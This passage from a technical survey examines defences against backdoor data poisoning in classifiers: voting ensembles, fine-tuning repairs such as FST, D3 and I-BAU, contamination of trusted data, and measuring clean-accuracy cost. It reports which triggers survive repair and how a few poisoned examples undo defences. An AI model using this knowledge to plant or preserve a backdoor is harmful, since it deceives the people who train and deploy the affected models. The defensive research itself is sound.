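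FLARE has the lowest ASR in every row, but it also ruins the classifier. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 5–6% of images would get the attacker's label by mistake, so ordinary errors could explain most of its ASR. For SAGE, the same calculation gives less than 1%, so the backdoor probably causes almost all of its remaining ASR of 13–46%. At the upper end of that range, the trigger works on nearly half of all images, which is still very useful to an attacker.

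Finding the verified examples may also take much more work than the number 22 suggests. Han and colleagues cite the study that introduced Meta-Sift, in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered features but correct labels. If an inspector recognises 14% of such images and 1% of the dataset is poisoned, finding two takes about 1,430 inspections on average:

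2 / (0.01 × 0.14) ≈ 1,430

The inspector could also approve a poisoned image as clean. These attacks poison 10% of the target class, so at the same miss rate there is about a 17% chance that at least one of the two "clean" images from that class is poisoned. Han and colleagues did not test how such a mistake affects SAGE. More careful forensic work would lower the risk but slow each inspection.

With no verified poisoned examples, the upper sum in the formula is zero and SAGE removes nothing. This is correct for a clean dataset, but SAGE would also remove nothing from a poisoned dataset if the inspector found no poison. If the inspector mistakes two clean images for poisoned ones, SAGE removes images that resemble them. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE on an unpoisoned dataset. In their tests with triggerless poisoning, which makes a model misclassify one particular image, 35–51% of the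 removed images were clean, but SAGE removed at most 2% of the dataset in total, so the loss was small. Drawing the verified clean images at random, without balancing the classes, raised the number of clean images removed from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

Meta-Sift selects a subset of the data that should be clean. Han and colleagues turned it into a filter by discarding the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that it ranked lowest. In the triggerless tests, this removed between 24 and 105 of the 500 poisoned images, while random removal would have caught about 10. This filter is clearly too weak, but we can infer little from it about how well Meta-Sift works for its intended use, because selecting 1,000 clean images out of 50,000 is much easier than finding every poisoned one.

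On a clean dataset, any subset that Meta-Sift selects is clean, so the only risk is that the subset represents the data poorly. Used as a filter, Meta-Sift would discard 1,000 good images. On poisoned data, even a small share of poisoned samples in the selected subset can matter. Han and colleagues report that the study that introduced Meta-Sift found that five defences that depend on trusted data collapsed when less than 1% of those data were poisoned.

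### Voting among separately trained models

All of these defences could fail against poison that their designers didn't expect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the poison looks like. The method divides the training data into *k* separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A hash function, which turns an example's content into a number, assigns each example to a part, so adding or removing one example affects only one model and at most one vote.

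Let *n₁* be the number of votes for the winning class and *n₂* the number for the runner-up. If there is a tie, the class with the lower number in a fixed list wins. The prediction cannot change after up to

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

additions or removals, where *t* is 1 if the runner-up has the lower class number and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the formula uses the rival that gives the smallest result.

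Suppose the film-review company trains 42 models, of which 30 label a complaint "negative" and 12 label it "positive". If "negative" comes first in the list, ρ is 9, because in the worst case nine changes flip nine votes and produce a 21–21 tie, which "negative" wins. If "positive" comes first, it would win that tie, so ρ is 8.

Altering a review counts as two changes, because it removes the original and adds a new version that the hash may assign to a different part. The guarantee therefore covers four altered reviews, whichever class comes first. It would cover nine only in a variant for attacks that change labels but not text, where each altered label affects a single model.

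The guarantee also applies to a review that contains "bb". As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, voting protects against backdoors if the trigger would not already mislead models trained on clean data. The company can calculate ρ from the data it has, poisoned or not. If the attacker made no more than ρ changes, the vote on that review is the same as it would have been without the attack. The vote is then "backdoor-free" in the never-poisoned sense, but this is proved for only one prediction at a time.

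The guarantee covers very little poison, however. These are results from Levine and Feizi, where the last column gives the number of changes for which half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified:

| Dataset | Models | Clean accuracy | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
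| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | – |

On CIFAR-10, nine changes amount to four altered images out of 50,000. Using more models raises the theoretical maximum for ρ, *k*/2, but each model then has less data and makes more mistakes, so the votes are closer. Accuracy falls by the same amount when nobody has poisoned the data.

The attacker in the film-review example altered 500 reviews, which counts as 1,000 changes. To cover that many changes, the company would need at least 2,000 models, each trained on about five reviews, and all the models would have to agree.

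A good base model could make such small training sets more useful. Levine and Feizi saw a similar benefit in their variant that defends against changed labels, where all the models share features learned from the unlabelled images. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 70.16% to 90.89%. But that variant assumes that the images are trustworthy, which isn't true if an attacker has inserted a trigger. A base model trained on data that the attacker never touched would avoid this problem.

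The base model must be clean, because a backdoor in it could influence every vote. The same is true of anything else the models share, so Levine and Feizi had to correct a standard training recipe that normalised images using averages from the whole dataset. They also had to sort the examples and fix the random seeds, because the guarantee requires the same data to produce the same model every time.

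*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each example in several models, in an arrangement that strengthens the guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any training method can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, partition voting already comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible. The company would then probably gain more from a better base model than from a more elaborate voting scheme.

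## Removing a backdoor by tuning on clean data

The defences described so far try to stop a model from learning a backdoor during tuning. If the film-review company has downloaded a base model that already has a backdoor, the simplest way to remove it is to train the model further on clean reviews. These do not contain "bb", so training to lower the model's average error on them (the clean loss) can remove the backdoor only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

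### When clean data is certain to work

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, prove that this side effect always occurs in sufficiently simple models. Let L₀ be the clean loss, L_p the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's label, and α the poisoning rate. The poisoned model θ_mix minimises

L_mix(θ) = α · L_p(θ) + (1 − α) · L₀(θ)

The proof assumes that both losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards in every direction like a bowl and have exactly one lowest point. Let θ* be the lowest point of L₀, which is the model that clean training would have produced. The distance between the two models then has an upper limit:

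‖θ_mix − θ*‖ ≤ α · ‖∇L_p(θ*)‖ / (α · σ_p + (1 − α) · σ₀)

Here σ_p and σ₀ measure the curvature of the two losses, and ‖∇L_p(θ*)‖ is the size of the poisoned loss's gradient at the clean model. If the two curvatures are equal, the limit is proportional to α, so it is ten times lower at 1% poison than at 10%.

The other half of the proof is a standard result about gradient descent. If the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, shrinks as 1/(σ₀t) at step *t*, the expected distance to θ* after *T* steps is at most a constant divided by *T*. According to Li and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean data brings the model within a distance ε of θ* after

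α · γ_p / (ε · (α · σ_p + (1 − α) · σ₀))

steps, where γ_p limits how quickly the gradient of L_p can change. The proof also assumes that the poisoned model starts more than a certain distance from θ*, which the theorem does not mention. With very little poison this may be false, but the same argument then gives a number of steps that doesn't depend on α, and the model still approaches θ*.

All of this depends on the bowl having one lowest point, so that clean training leads to the same θ* from any poisoned model. A deep network has a huge number of weight settings with almost no clean loss, and the trigger works in some of them. A backdoored network is already close to one where it works. Its clean loss is nearly zero, so the gradient is too, and training can stop with the backdoor intact.

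Li and colleagues also tested deep networks. They trained a small image network on half of MNIST or CIFAR-10, poisoned it once, and then fine-tuned it in up to 15 rounds on clean images from the other half, rotating or recolouring the images a little more each time. The attacks gradually weakened, as the theory predicts, but two results did not fit it:

- Backdoors survived longer as the poisoning rate rose, but only up to a point. At still higher rates they survived for fewer rounds and eventually for none.
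- Training for 20 epochs per round instead of 5 made little difference, perhaps because the weights were stuck in a local minimum.

Raising the learning rate worked much better. At a rate of 0.5, no backdoor survived even one round, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 ended at 60%. A schedule that climbed to 0.5 and then fell back to zero removed most backdoors in one round, with a final accuracy of 91%. However, a backdoor counted as removed once its ASR was 50% or lower, so it could still work on nearly half of all images.

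### Why plain fine-tuning often fails

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) report the most optimistic results in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. They poisoned 10% of the training data and got their best results when the user adapts a downloaded model to a new task, which requires fine-tuning anyway. A single epoch of fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) on one backdoored image encoder from 99.8% to 12.7%. When they replaced the last layer of a CIFAR-100 classifier and fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-10, the ASR of BadNets fell from 94.5% to 22.1% after 100 epochs.

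Fine-tuning was much less effective when the task stayed the same. The Blended attack still succeeded 97.8% of the time after Sha and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 epochs on a clean copy of the entire training set. To remove it, they needed super-fine-tuning, in which the learning rate repeatedly swings between 0.0003 and 0.1, and later between 0.0003 and 0.001. This reduced the attack success rate to 8.1%. The paper's title is therefore too optimistic about ordinary fine-tuning. A defender with the whole clean training set could also train a new model from scratch, so super-fine-tuning mainly saves computing time in this case.

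In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) used only 1,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images and varied the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 20%. Fine-tuning worked well at rates of 10% and above but mostly failed at lower rates. The convex theory would suggest the opposite, since less poison should leave the model closer to a clean one.

They explain this result through the network's features, the numbers it passes to its last layer. With 10% poison, the features of triggered images formed a separate group, so the last layer could learn to classify that group differently. With 1% poison, they were mixed with the features of clean images from the target class, so a last layer that recognises the target class will also classify triggered images as that class. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the features, which can distort distances.

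A more direct test was to force the features to change. Min and colleagues replaced the last layer with random weights and then either tuned the whole network or kept the new layer frozen and tuned the rest. These are the ASRs with 1% poison:

| Attack | No repair | Plain fine-tuning | New last layer, everything tuned | New last layer frozen, rest tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 99.83% | 16.72% | 3.18% |
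| Blended | 98.12% | 82.36% | 61.23% | 8.50% |
| SSBA | 79.54% | 30.16% | 21.04% | 5.58% |
| Label-consistent | 99.16% | 94.83% | 89.86% | 64.97% |

The SSBA attack gives each image its own faint pattern. A network with a frozen random layer must rearrange its features to classify images correctly. This option was the most effective against every attack, which supports the explanation, although the label-consistent attack still worked on most images.

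Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, looked at the weights instead of the features. They fine-tuned backdoored networks on all the clean data available and examined the straight line from the starting weights through the fine-tuned ones:

θ_t = θ_init + t · (θ_ft − θ_init)

The network is the original at *t* = 0 and the fine-tuned version at *t* = 1. Between them, the clean loss fell, but for three of the four attacks the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's label stayed low, so the trigger still worked. Moving past *t* = 1 raised this backdoor loss sharply with little harm to clean accuracy, which means fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too early.

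They explain this with a quadratic approximation. If the starting weights are a local minimum of the backdoor loss L_b, then

L_b(θ_t) − L_b(θ_init) ≈ (t² / 2) · (θ_ft − θ_init)ᵀ H (θ_ft − θ_init)

where *H* contains the second derivatives of L_b at the start. Moving twice as far along the same line quadruples the increase. But *H* can be zero in some directions, and moving in those directions leaves the backdoor as it was. Distance from the starting weights therefore helps only if the path leads out of the region where the trigger works.

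### The main repair methods

Fine-pruning assumes that the backdoor occupies parts of the network that clean images hardly activate. The defender runs the trusted data through the network and measures the average activation of each channel, usually in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes channels, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit, and fine-tunes the remaining network. If the backdoor and the task share channels, pruning cannot remove the backdoor without also damaging performance on the task.

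Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights, because such changes can make a backdoored network predict the target class even without a trigger. It gives each neuron a mask *m* between 0 and 1 and solves

min over m of [ β · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − β) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

Here *w* and *b* are the network's weights and biases, L is the clean loss, and δ and ξ are small changes chosen to raise that loss as much as possible. A neuron that makes the network more sensitive to these changes gets a low mask, and the defender removes all neurons with masks below a threshold. *TARE* reports that *BackdoorBench* uses test-set ASR to set ANP's threshold. A real defender doesn't have this figure, so published results can overstate how well ANP would work in practice.

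Neural attention distillation (NAD) first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on the trusted data. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original network is the student. At each chosen layer *l*, NAD adds up the squared activations of all channels to get a map *a* of where the network is active. The student then minimises

L_CE + β · Σ_l ‖ a_teacher / ‖a_teacher‖ − a_student / ‖a_student‖ ‖

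where L_CE is the ordinary classification loss. The obvious weakness is that the teacher is itself a product of plain fine-tuning. If it still has the backdoor, the student has little reason to lose it.

I-BAU trains the network to resist a trigger that it has to guess:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/n) · Σ_i L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

The inner problem is to find one small change δ that causes as many errors as possible when added to all the trusted images. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the network gives the right labels despite δ. δ is meant to exploit the same weakness as the real trigger, but a trigger that bends the image or differs for every input may not resemble any single δ.

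FT-SAM is fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights whose neighbours also have a low clean loss:

min over θ of max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v)

At each step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) temporarily shifts the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This changes the weights more than plain fine-tuning does when the clean loss is already low. FT-SAM also rescales the temporary shift so that it moves large weights further.

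Feature-shift tuning (FST), the method that Min and colleagues propose, starts by replacing the last layer with random weights. It then tunes the entire network to minimise

L(θ, w) + α · ⟨w, w_orig⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w_orig‖

where *w* is the new last layer, w_orig the backdoored one, and α now sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product is large when the two layers point in similar directions, so minimising it pushes them apart and the features have to adapt. After every step, the method rescales *w* to its original length, since otherwise it could lower the penalty without limit just by growing.

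Distance-driven detoxification (D3) rewards distance directly:

min over θ of −d(θ_s, θ_init,s) + λ · max(0, L(θ) − ε)

The distance *d* covers only part of the network, θ_s, which Wei, Liu and Zha choose to be its fully connected layers. The weights in these layers must keep roughly their original overall size. With ε = 0.1, clean loss matters only when it rises above 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct label. Below that level, the method can move the weights further away.

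FST and D3 look different but are closely related. If *w* has the same length *C* as w_orig, then

‖w − w_orig‖² = 2C² − 2⟨w, w_orig⟩

Minimising FST's inner product is therefore the same as maximising the distance. In a ResNet, which has a single fully connected layer, both methods push the same weights away from their starting values. The remaining differences are FST's random start and D3's tolerance for a small clean loss.

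### Which backdoors the methods remove

Wei, Liu and Zha compared most of these methods on CIFAR-10 models trained on 10% poisoned data, using 2,500 trusted images. The table shows the ASR after each repair.

| Attack | None | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | I-BAU | FT-SAM | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03% | 1.48% | 57.13% | 2.14% | 4.88% | 1.21% | 2.28% | 0.74% |
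| Input-aware | 98.26% | 1.72% | 0.04% | 1.68% | 1.32% | 27.08% | 1.54% | 0.06% |
| WaNet | 89.73% | 17.10% | 1.09% | 22.98% | 2.22% | 5.21% | 1.31% | 0.04% |
| LF | 99.28% | 78.44% | 98.97% | 47.83% | 39.99% | 44.96% | 6.89% | 1.31% |
| Blended | 99.92% | 96.11% | 99.26% | 97.69% | 84.88% | 50.53% | 11.61% | 0.22% |

Fine-tuning works against BadNets, but almost no defence works against Blended, so testing only one of these attacks would give misleading results. NAD performs about as well as fine-tuning against every attack except LF, which hides its trigger in the low frequencies of the image. This similarity is expected because NAD's teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network.

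Repeated runs confirm that the success of these repairs depends heavily on the attack. *TARE* counts a backdoor as cleared if its ASR is at most 5%. With 10% poison and the benchmark's standard training schedule, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD cleared BadNets in all 33 cases (three repairs on each of eleven models). Against Blended, LF, Refool (which adds a fake reflection) and FTrojanNN (another frequency-based attack), the same repairs succeeded in only 1 of 69 cases. Those 69 cases come from 23 backdoored models, so they are not fully independent, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

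Fine-pruning removed BadNets from all eleven of those models, yet left an ASR of 57.13% in the table above. Both studies used the same benchmark, network and poisoning rate. The difference may be due to chance, since the table uses only one model per attack, or to different pruning settings.

The table also shows that, across the seven attacks Wei, Liu and Zha tested, fine-tuning reduced ASR to below 20% in every model whose clean accuracy started below 91.5%, and left it above 70% in every model that started higher. This may be because fine-tuning changes a model more when it has more errors to correct, which is the explanation Wu and colleagues gave for their label-consistent attack.

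However, *TARE* found that the better-trained model was easier to repair for both BadNets and WaNet, so starting accuracy cannot be the main reason. When the training schedule never lowered the learning rate, which makes the starting model less accurate, the three repairs removed BadNets in only 15 of 33 cases, compared with all 33 under the standard schedule. For WaNet, they succeeded in 21 of 24 cases with such a schedule and in all 33 with the standard one. A tester should keep the attacker's training schedule fixed when comparing attacks, or a difference in schedule could look like a difference between triggers.

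Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning removes the Blended backdoor at a 10% poisoning rate, but fine-tuning failed to remove it in the other three studies. Min and colleagues' network, learning rates and method of training the backdoored model all differed from those in at least some of the other studies, and any of these could explain the different result. The safest conclusion is that plain fine-tuning is less reliable at low poisoning rates but can also fail at high ones.

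At low poisoning rates, FST did much better than the alternatives. Across 19 CIFAR-10 set-ups with 0.3% to 5% poison, Min and colleagues report an average ASR of 0.52% for FST, with a maximum of 3.07%. ANP averaged 7.90%, mostly because it left the ASR of one label-consistent attack at 98.17%. A simplified version of FT-SAM averaged 22.09%. For I-BAU, the paper gives an average of 54.46%, but the 19 results in the same table average only about 21%. This mistake also inflates FST's stated lead over I-BAU across two datasets to 32 points, when it should be about 16.

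FST needs adjusting for some networks. The classifier of a VGG-19 has several fully connected layers, and FST failed to remove the backdoor when applied only to the last one but worked when applied to all of them. A tester who reports that FST or D3 failed should therefore specify which layers the method pushed away from their starting weights.

### The amount of trusted data

The same repair can succeed or fail depending on how much clean data the defender has. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set and a maximum learning rate of 0.1, Sha and colleagues' super-fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the Blended attack to 4.4%. With 10% (5,000 images), still twice the usual 5%, the ASR was 95.4%.

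More aggressive tuning can make up for a smaller set. On CIFAR-100, again with 10% of the data, raising the maximum learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the ASR of Blended from 98.8% to 0.4%, but also somewhat reduced clean accuracy. FST appears to need very little data. With 50 CIFAR-10 images (0.1% of the training set), its overall ASR in tests with BadNets and Blended was still below 2%. A repair that fails with a small set may therefore need different settings rather than more data, so a fair comparison should tune the learning rate separately for each amount of data.

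Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, varied the amount of data for models that find and label several objects in one picture. A trigger on an object can make such a model mislabel the object or miss it, and the defender doesn't know which the attacker wants.

Their method is related to I-BAU. It takes one object at a time and searches for a small change inside the object's box that either raises the score of a wrong label or lowers all the scores until the object disappears. It favours whichever is easier, because they assume that is closer to what the backdoor does. It then trains the detector to recognise the object despite the change. An extra loss term applies only to the predictions for that object, because the ordinary detection loss averages over so many other predictions that the correction would have little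 effect.

Dunnett and colleagues cut the trusted data from 5% to 1.25% of the training set, or from 500 to about 125 images for Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) and from 100 to about 25 for MTSD (traffic signs). The median ASR rose from 16.3% to 26.9% on Pascal VOC and from 3.7% to 10.8% on MTSD. This loss is moderate, given that the best of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and FT-SAM left medians of 94.5% and 65.3% even with the full 5%. Results also varied more with less data, so a tester needs more repetitions for small trusted sets than for large ones.

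The medians combine two kinds of attack. With 5% trusted data on Pascal VOC, the method left a median ASR of 12.6% for wrong labels and 37.9% for disappearing objects. Detectors without a backdoor also miss some objects, and every miss counts as a success for the disappearance attack. Without the ASR floor, we can't tell how much of the 37.9% is due to the backdoor.

### Where the trusted data come from

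Most tests take the trusted data from the same collection as the training data, but a real defender may have to use pictures from elsewhere. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared several sources, always with a trusted set of 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10 they used:

- clean images that the backdoored model had already seen in training
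- images from the same collection that they had held back
- images with altered brightness
- synthetic images from a generative model
- external images, taken from ImageNet and reduced in size.

Fine-tuning on images the model had seen in training preserved clean accuracy best, but it sometimes removed the backdoor less effectively than fine-tuning on unfamiliar images. This happened with plain fine-tuning against the Blended attack. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar images push the weights further from their starting values. This agrees with the findings about distance on which D3 is based, and with Li and colleagues' finding that backdoors faded faster when the new data differed more from the old.

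Repair worked against BadNets with every data source. Across six repairs and the four sources other than seen images, the highest ASR was 3.23%. Unfamiliar data reduced accuracy, which for plain fine-tuning was 88.72% with held-back images and 76.42% with external ones. The paper's abstract concludes that effective repair requires trusted data from the original distribution. The detailed results support this for keeping the model useful, but not for removing the backdoor. They suggest that unfamiliar data makes removal less predictable, improving it for some attacks and worsening it for others.

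Wei, Yang and colleagues also propose a way to make external images more suitable for the repair. They first change each image slightly, by at most 0.1 per pixel, so that the backdoored model classifies it correctly with more confidence. For plain fine-tuning with external images, this raised accuracy from 76.42% to 85.06%, while ASR fell from 1.67% to 1.14%.

The adjustment could add something like the attacker's trigger to images from the target class, because that would also increase the model's confidence in the correct label. The trusted set would then contain the equivalent of clean-label poison. The researchers saw no such patterns in the images they inspected, and the limit on pixel changes rules out large triggers. But a faint trigger might fit within that limit, so tests should include one.

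Synthetic data can be enough for some repairs. With 2,500 generated images that resemble CIFAR-10, D3 left an ASR of 1.11% for BadNets, 0.20% for Blended and 0.04% for WaNet. The film-review company could try the repair with reviews taken from another website or written by a language model. It should also record whether the backdoored model saw any of the trusted reviews in training, because that can affect both accuracy and how well the repair removes the backdoor.

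### Poison in the trusted data

Every method in this section assumes that the trusted data are clean. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (*META-SIFT*, 2022) tested what happens when a few poisoned examples get into the trusted set. They used a traffic-sign classifier with 5% BadNets poison and a trusted set of 1,000 images, and tested two repairs, I-BAU and Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger, adds it to trusted images while keeping their correct labels, and fine-tunes the model on the result.

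| Repair | ASR without repair | ASR, clean trusted set | Poisoned images added | ASR, contaminated trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 97.4% | 12.58% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | 97.4% | 18.83% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.67% |

Eight poisoned images, or 0.8% of the trusted set, were enough to undo most of I-BAU's repair. Zeng and colleagues explain the difference between I-BAU and Neural Cleanse by the number of trusted images to which each adds a reconstructed trigger. These images train the model to ignore the trigger, which counteracts the effect of the poisoned images. I-BAU uses fewer of them, so it takes less poison to outweigh them.

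The other repairs probably have the same problem, since they also train the model to give the labels in the trusted set. If a complaint with "bb" and the label "positive" gets into that set, keeping the backdoor helps the model reach a low loss on it. D3 and FST push the weights away from their starting values, but this doesn't stop the model from learning the trigger again during tuning.

Checking the data by hand may not prevent this. Suppose a clean-label attack has poisoned 1% of a dataset, and the defender picks 1,000 examples at random. About ten will be poisoned, and at the 86% miss rate of the annotators in the same study, eight or nine would remain after checking. Eight poisoned images were enough to defeat I-BAU, although those had wrong labels, which may do more harm but are easier for people to spot. Meta-Sift can select the trusted set automatically, and the 1,000 images it selected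 in the CIFAR-10 tests contained no poison.

For the film-review company, 0.8% of a trusted set of 346 reviews is about three reviews. The company can repeat each repair with zero, one, three and ten poisoned reviews in the trusted set, and with 87 trusted reviews (1.25%) instead of 346. It needs several backdoored models for each attack, but it can reuse them for all of these repairs.

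## Measuring what a defence costs in clean accuracy

A defence changes weights that the model also needs for its ordinary task, so it can lower clean accuracy. Papers usually report this drop as the backdoored model's clean accuracy before the defence minus its clean accuracy afterwards. For CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets backdoor, *TARE* reports a drop of 1.01 percentage points for fine-tuning and 3.85 for I-BAU. These figures may not measure the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor.

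Part of the loss in clean accuracy may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Fine-tuning a network on 2,500 trusted images to repair it can make it forget some of what it learned from the other 47,500, even if none of those contained a trigger. The measured loss also depends on how accurate the model was before the defence. If the attacker stopped training too early, a defence that includes more training can raise accuracy, which makes the measured loss negative. A tester who has only the backdoored model cannot separate these effects from the loss caused by removing the backdoor.

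### Running the same defence on a never-poisoned twin

*TARE* adds the missing comparison by applying the same defence to a matching model that was never poisoned, which gives four accuracies. The table shows them for fine-tuning, averaged over eleven seeds. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| | Before the defence | After the defence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 91.64% | 90.63% | 1.01 |
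| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 |
| Twin minus poisoned model | 2.06 | 2.94 | −0.88 |

If *Q* is clean accuracy and *D* is the defence, then

reported cost = Q(poisoned) − Q(D(poisoned))

twin's cost = Q(twin) − Q(D(twin))

reported cost = twin's cost + extra cost with poison

For fine-tuning, the last line is 1.01 = 0.13 + 0.88. The paper is named after the twin's loss in clean accuracy, because a tare is the weight of an empty container, which a shopkeeper subtracts from the scale reading.

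Some papers subtract the defended model's accuracy from that of a clean model instead. The result then also includes the difference in accuracy between the clean and poisoned models before any defence. By this measure, the drop for fine-tuning in the table would be about 3.1 points, of which 2.06 come from the poisoning.

These results cover eight defences against BadNets, including SAU, which trains the model to resist small image changes that fool it both before and after the repair.

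| Defence | Reported cost | Twin's cost | Extra cost with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) | 9.39 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

SAU and I-BAU reduce the twin's clean accuracy more than the poisoned model's. The twin starts 2.06 points higher, but after I-BAU the two models are only 0.21 points apart, so the defence brings both down to about the same accuracy and the better model loses more. The poisoned model's smaller loss is therefore not evidence that having a backdoor to remove makes a repair less damaging. Fine-pruning appears to leave the poisoned model's accuracy unchanged or slightly higher, but it lowers the twin's by about a point.

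A lower starting accuracy can change how much accuracy a model loses to a defence even if there is no backdoor, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of removal either. *TARE* tested this on clean models deliberately weakened by training them either on data with up to 3% wrong labels or on only 75–90% of the data. With the larger handicap, just over one point for both kinds, the models with wrong labels lost 0.65 points less to the defences than their twins did. The models with too little data lost 0.25 points more, although that difference could be due to chance. Since poisoning could resemble either kind of damage, nobody can say how much of the 0.88-point loss for fine-tuning is due to removal. The safest course is to publish the reported loss and the twin's loss side by side, without subtracting one from the other.

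The never-poisoned twin has to be clean enough to serve as a control. BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most of these twins had ten poisoned images among 50,000. With BadNets, these had almost no effect. With Blended, they raised the attack success rate to between 11% and 16%, compared with a floor of 2–3%, so the Blended twins were limited to one poisoned image. When *TARE* bypassed the restriction and used no poison at all, the twin's measured loss of clean accuracy changed by at most 0.35 points. For fine-tuning, the change was 0.07 points, indistinguishable from zero.

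Accuracy losses this small are hard to measure. Suppose the film-review company compares a defended and an undefended classifier on the same 1,000 test reviews, and exactly one of the two classifiers is right on 3% of the reviews. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about √(0.03 / 1,000), or 0.55 percentage points, so the company could not tell a loss of 0.13 points from zero. It would need many more reviews and several random seeds.

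A tester who plants the poison can always train a twin, but a user who receives a suspicious model usually can't, because that requires knowing which examples to leave out. The user could instead try an independently trained clean model with the same architecture and recipe. In the BadNets experiments, using another seed's twin changed the estimated loss in clean accuracy by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average for fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU. The change was 1.58 to 6.79 points for Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL, so one substitute model is not enough for those defences.

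The same four-cell table can be used for backdoor-resistant tuning, with ordinary fine-tuning in place of the undefended model. Tang and colleagues' honeypot experiments provide results only for the poisoned-data row. To fill the clean-data row, a tester would run both procedures on the same reviews without the poison.

### A training schedule that reverses the sign of the cost

The measured change in clean accuracy depends on the accuracy before the defence, so one setting in the attacker's training recipe can turn a loss into a gain. Networks usually train with a learning rate that falls towards the end, which lets the weights settle and raises accuracy. For most attacks, BackdoorBench lowers the rate smoothly to zero over 100 epochs. For WaNet, BPP (which reduces the number of colours in an image) and Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, it schedules drops after 100, 200, 300 and 400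 epochs, but training ends after 100, so the rate never falls. The original code for these attacks trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs, and *TARE* concludes that the benchmark shortened the training without rescheduling the drops.

To test whether this was the cause, *TARE* swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table shows the effect on the never-poisoned twins, again with eleven seeds per row. A negative cost means the defence raised the twin's accuracy.

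| Attack recipe | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy | Cost of fine-tuning | Cost of fine-pruning | Cost of NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, original | Constant | 91.50% | −1.99 | −1.68 | −1.85 |
| WaNet, changed | Falling | 94.18% | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| BadNets, original | Falling | 93.71% | 0.13 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| BadNets, changed | Constant | 91.09% | −2.29 | −1.95 | −2.00 |

The schedule, rather than the attack, predicted whether clean accuracy rose or fell in 131 of the 132 comparisons. None of the twins had a working backdoor, so the gains cannot come from removing one.

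Fine-tuning brings all four twins to between 93.4% and 93.7%, although they start as much as 3.1 points apart. A model therefore loses roughly its starting accuracy minus 93.5%. An undertrained model gains accuracy because fine-tuning finishes its training. This rule does not hold for every defence or network. I-BAU does not bring models to a fixed accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 fine-pruning left the twins up to five points apart.

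The effect is larger on harder data. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the undertrained WaNet twin by 4.54 points, and the advantage disappeared with a falling learning rate. *TARE* reproduced the effect in a second toolkit, BackdoorBox, by cutting its WaNet training from 200 epochs to 100. The twin started 8.61 points lower, and fine-tuning then produced an apparent gain of 6.10 points.

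A real attacker may well supply an undertrained model, and the user would then benefit from fine-tuning it, but they would benefit just as much if the model were clean. The accuracy figure is misleading only when someone reads it as evidence that removing a backdoor doesn't reduce clean accuracy, or compares it with the accuracy loss for an attack that used a proper training schedule.

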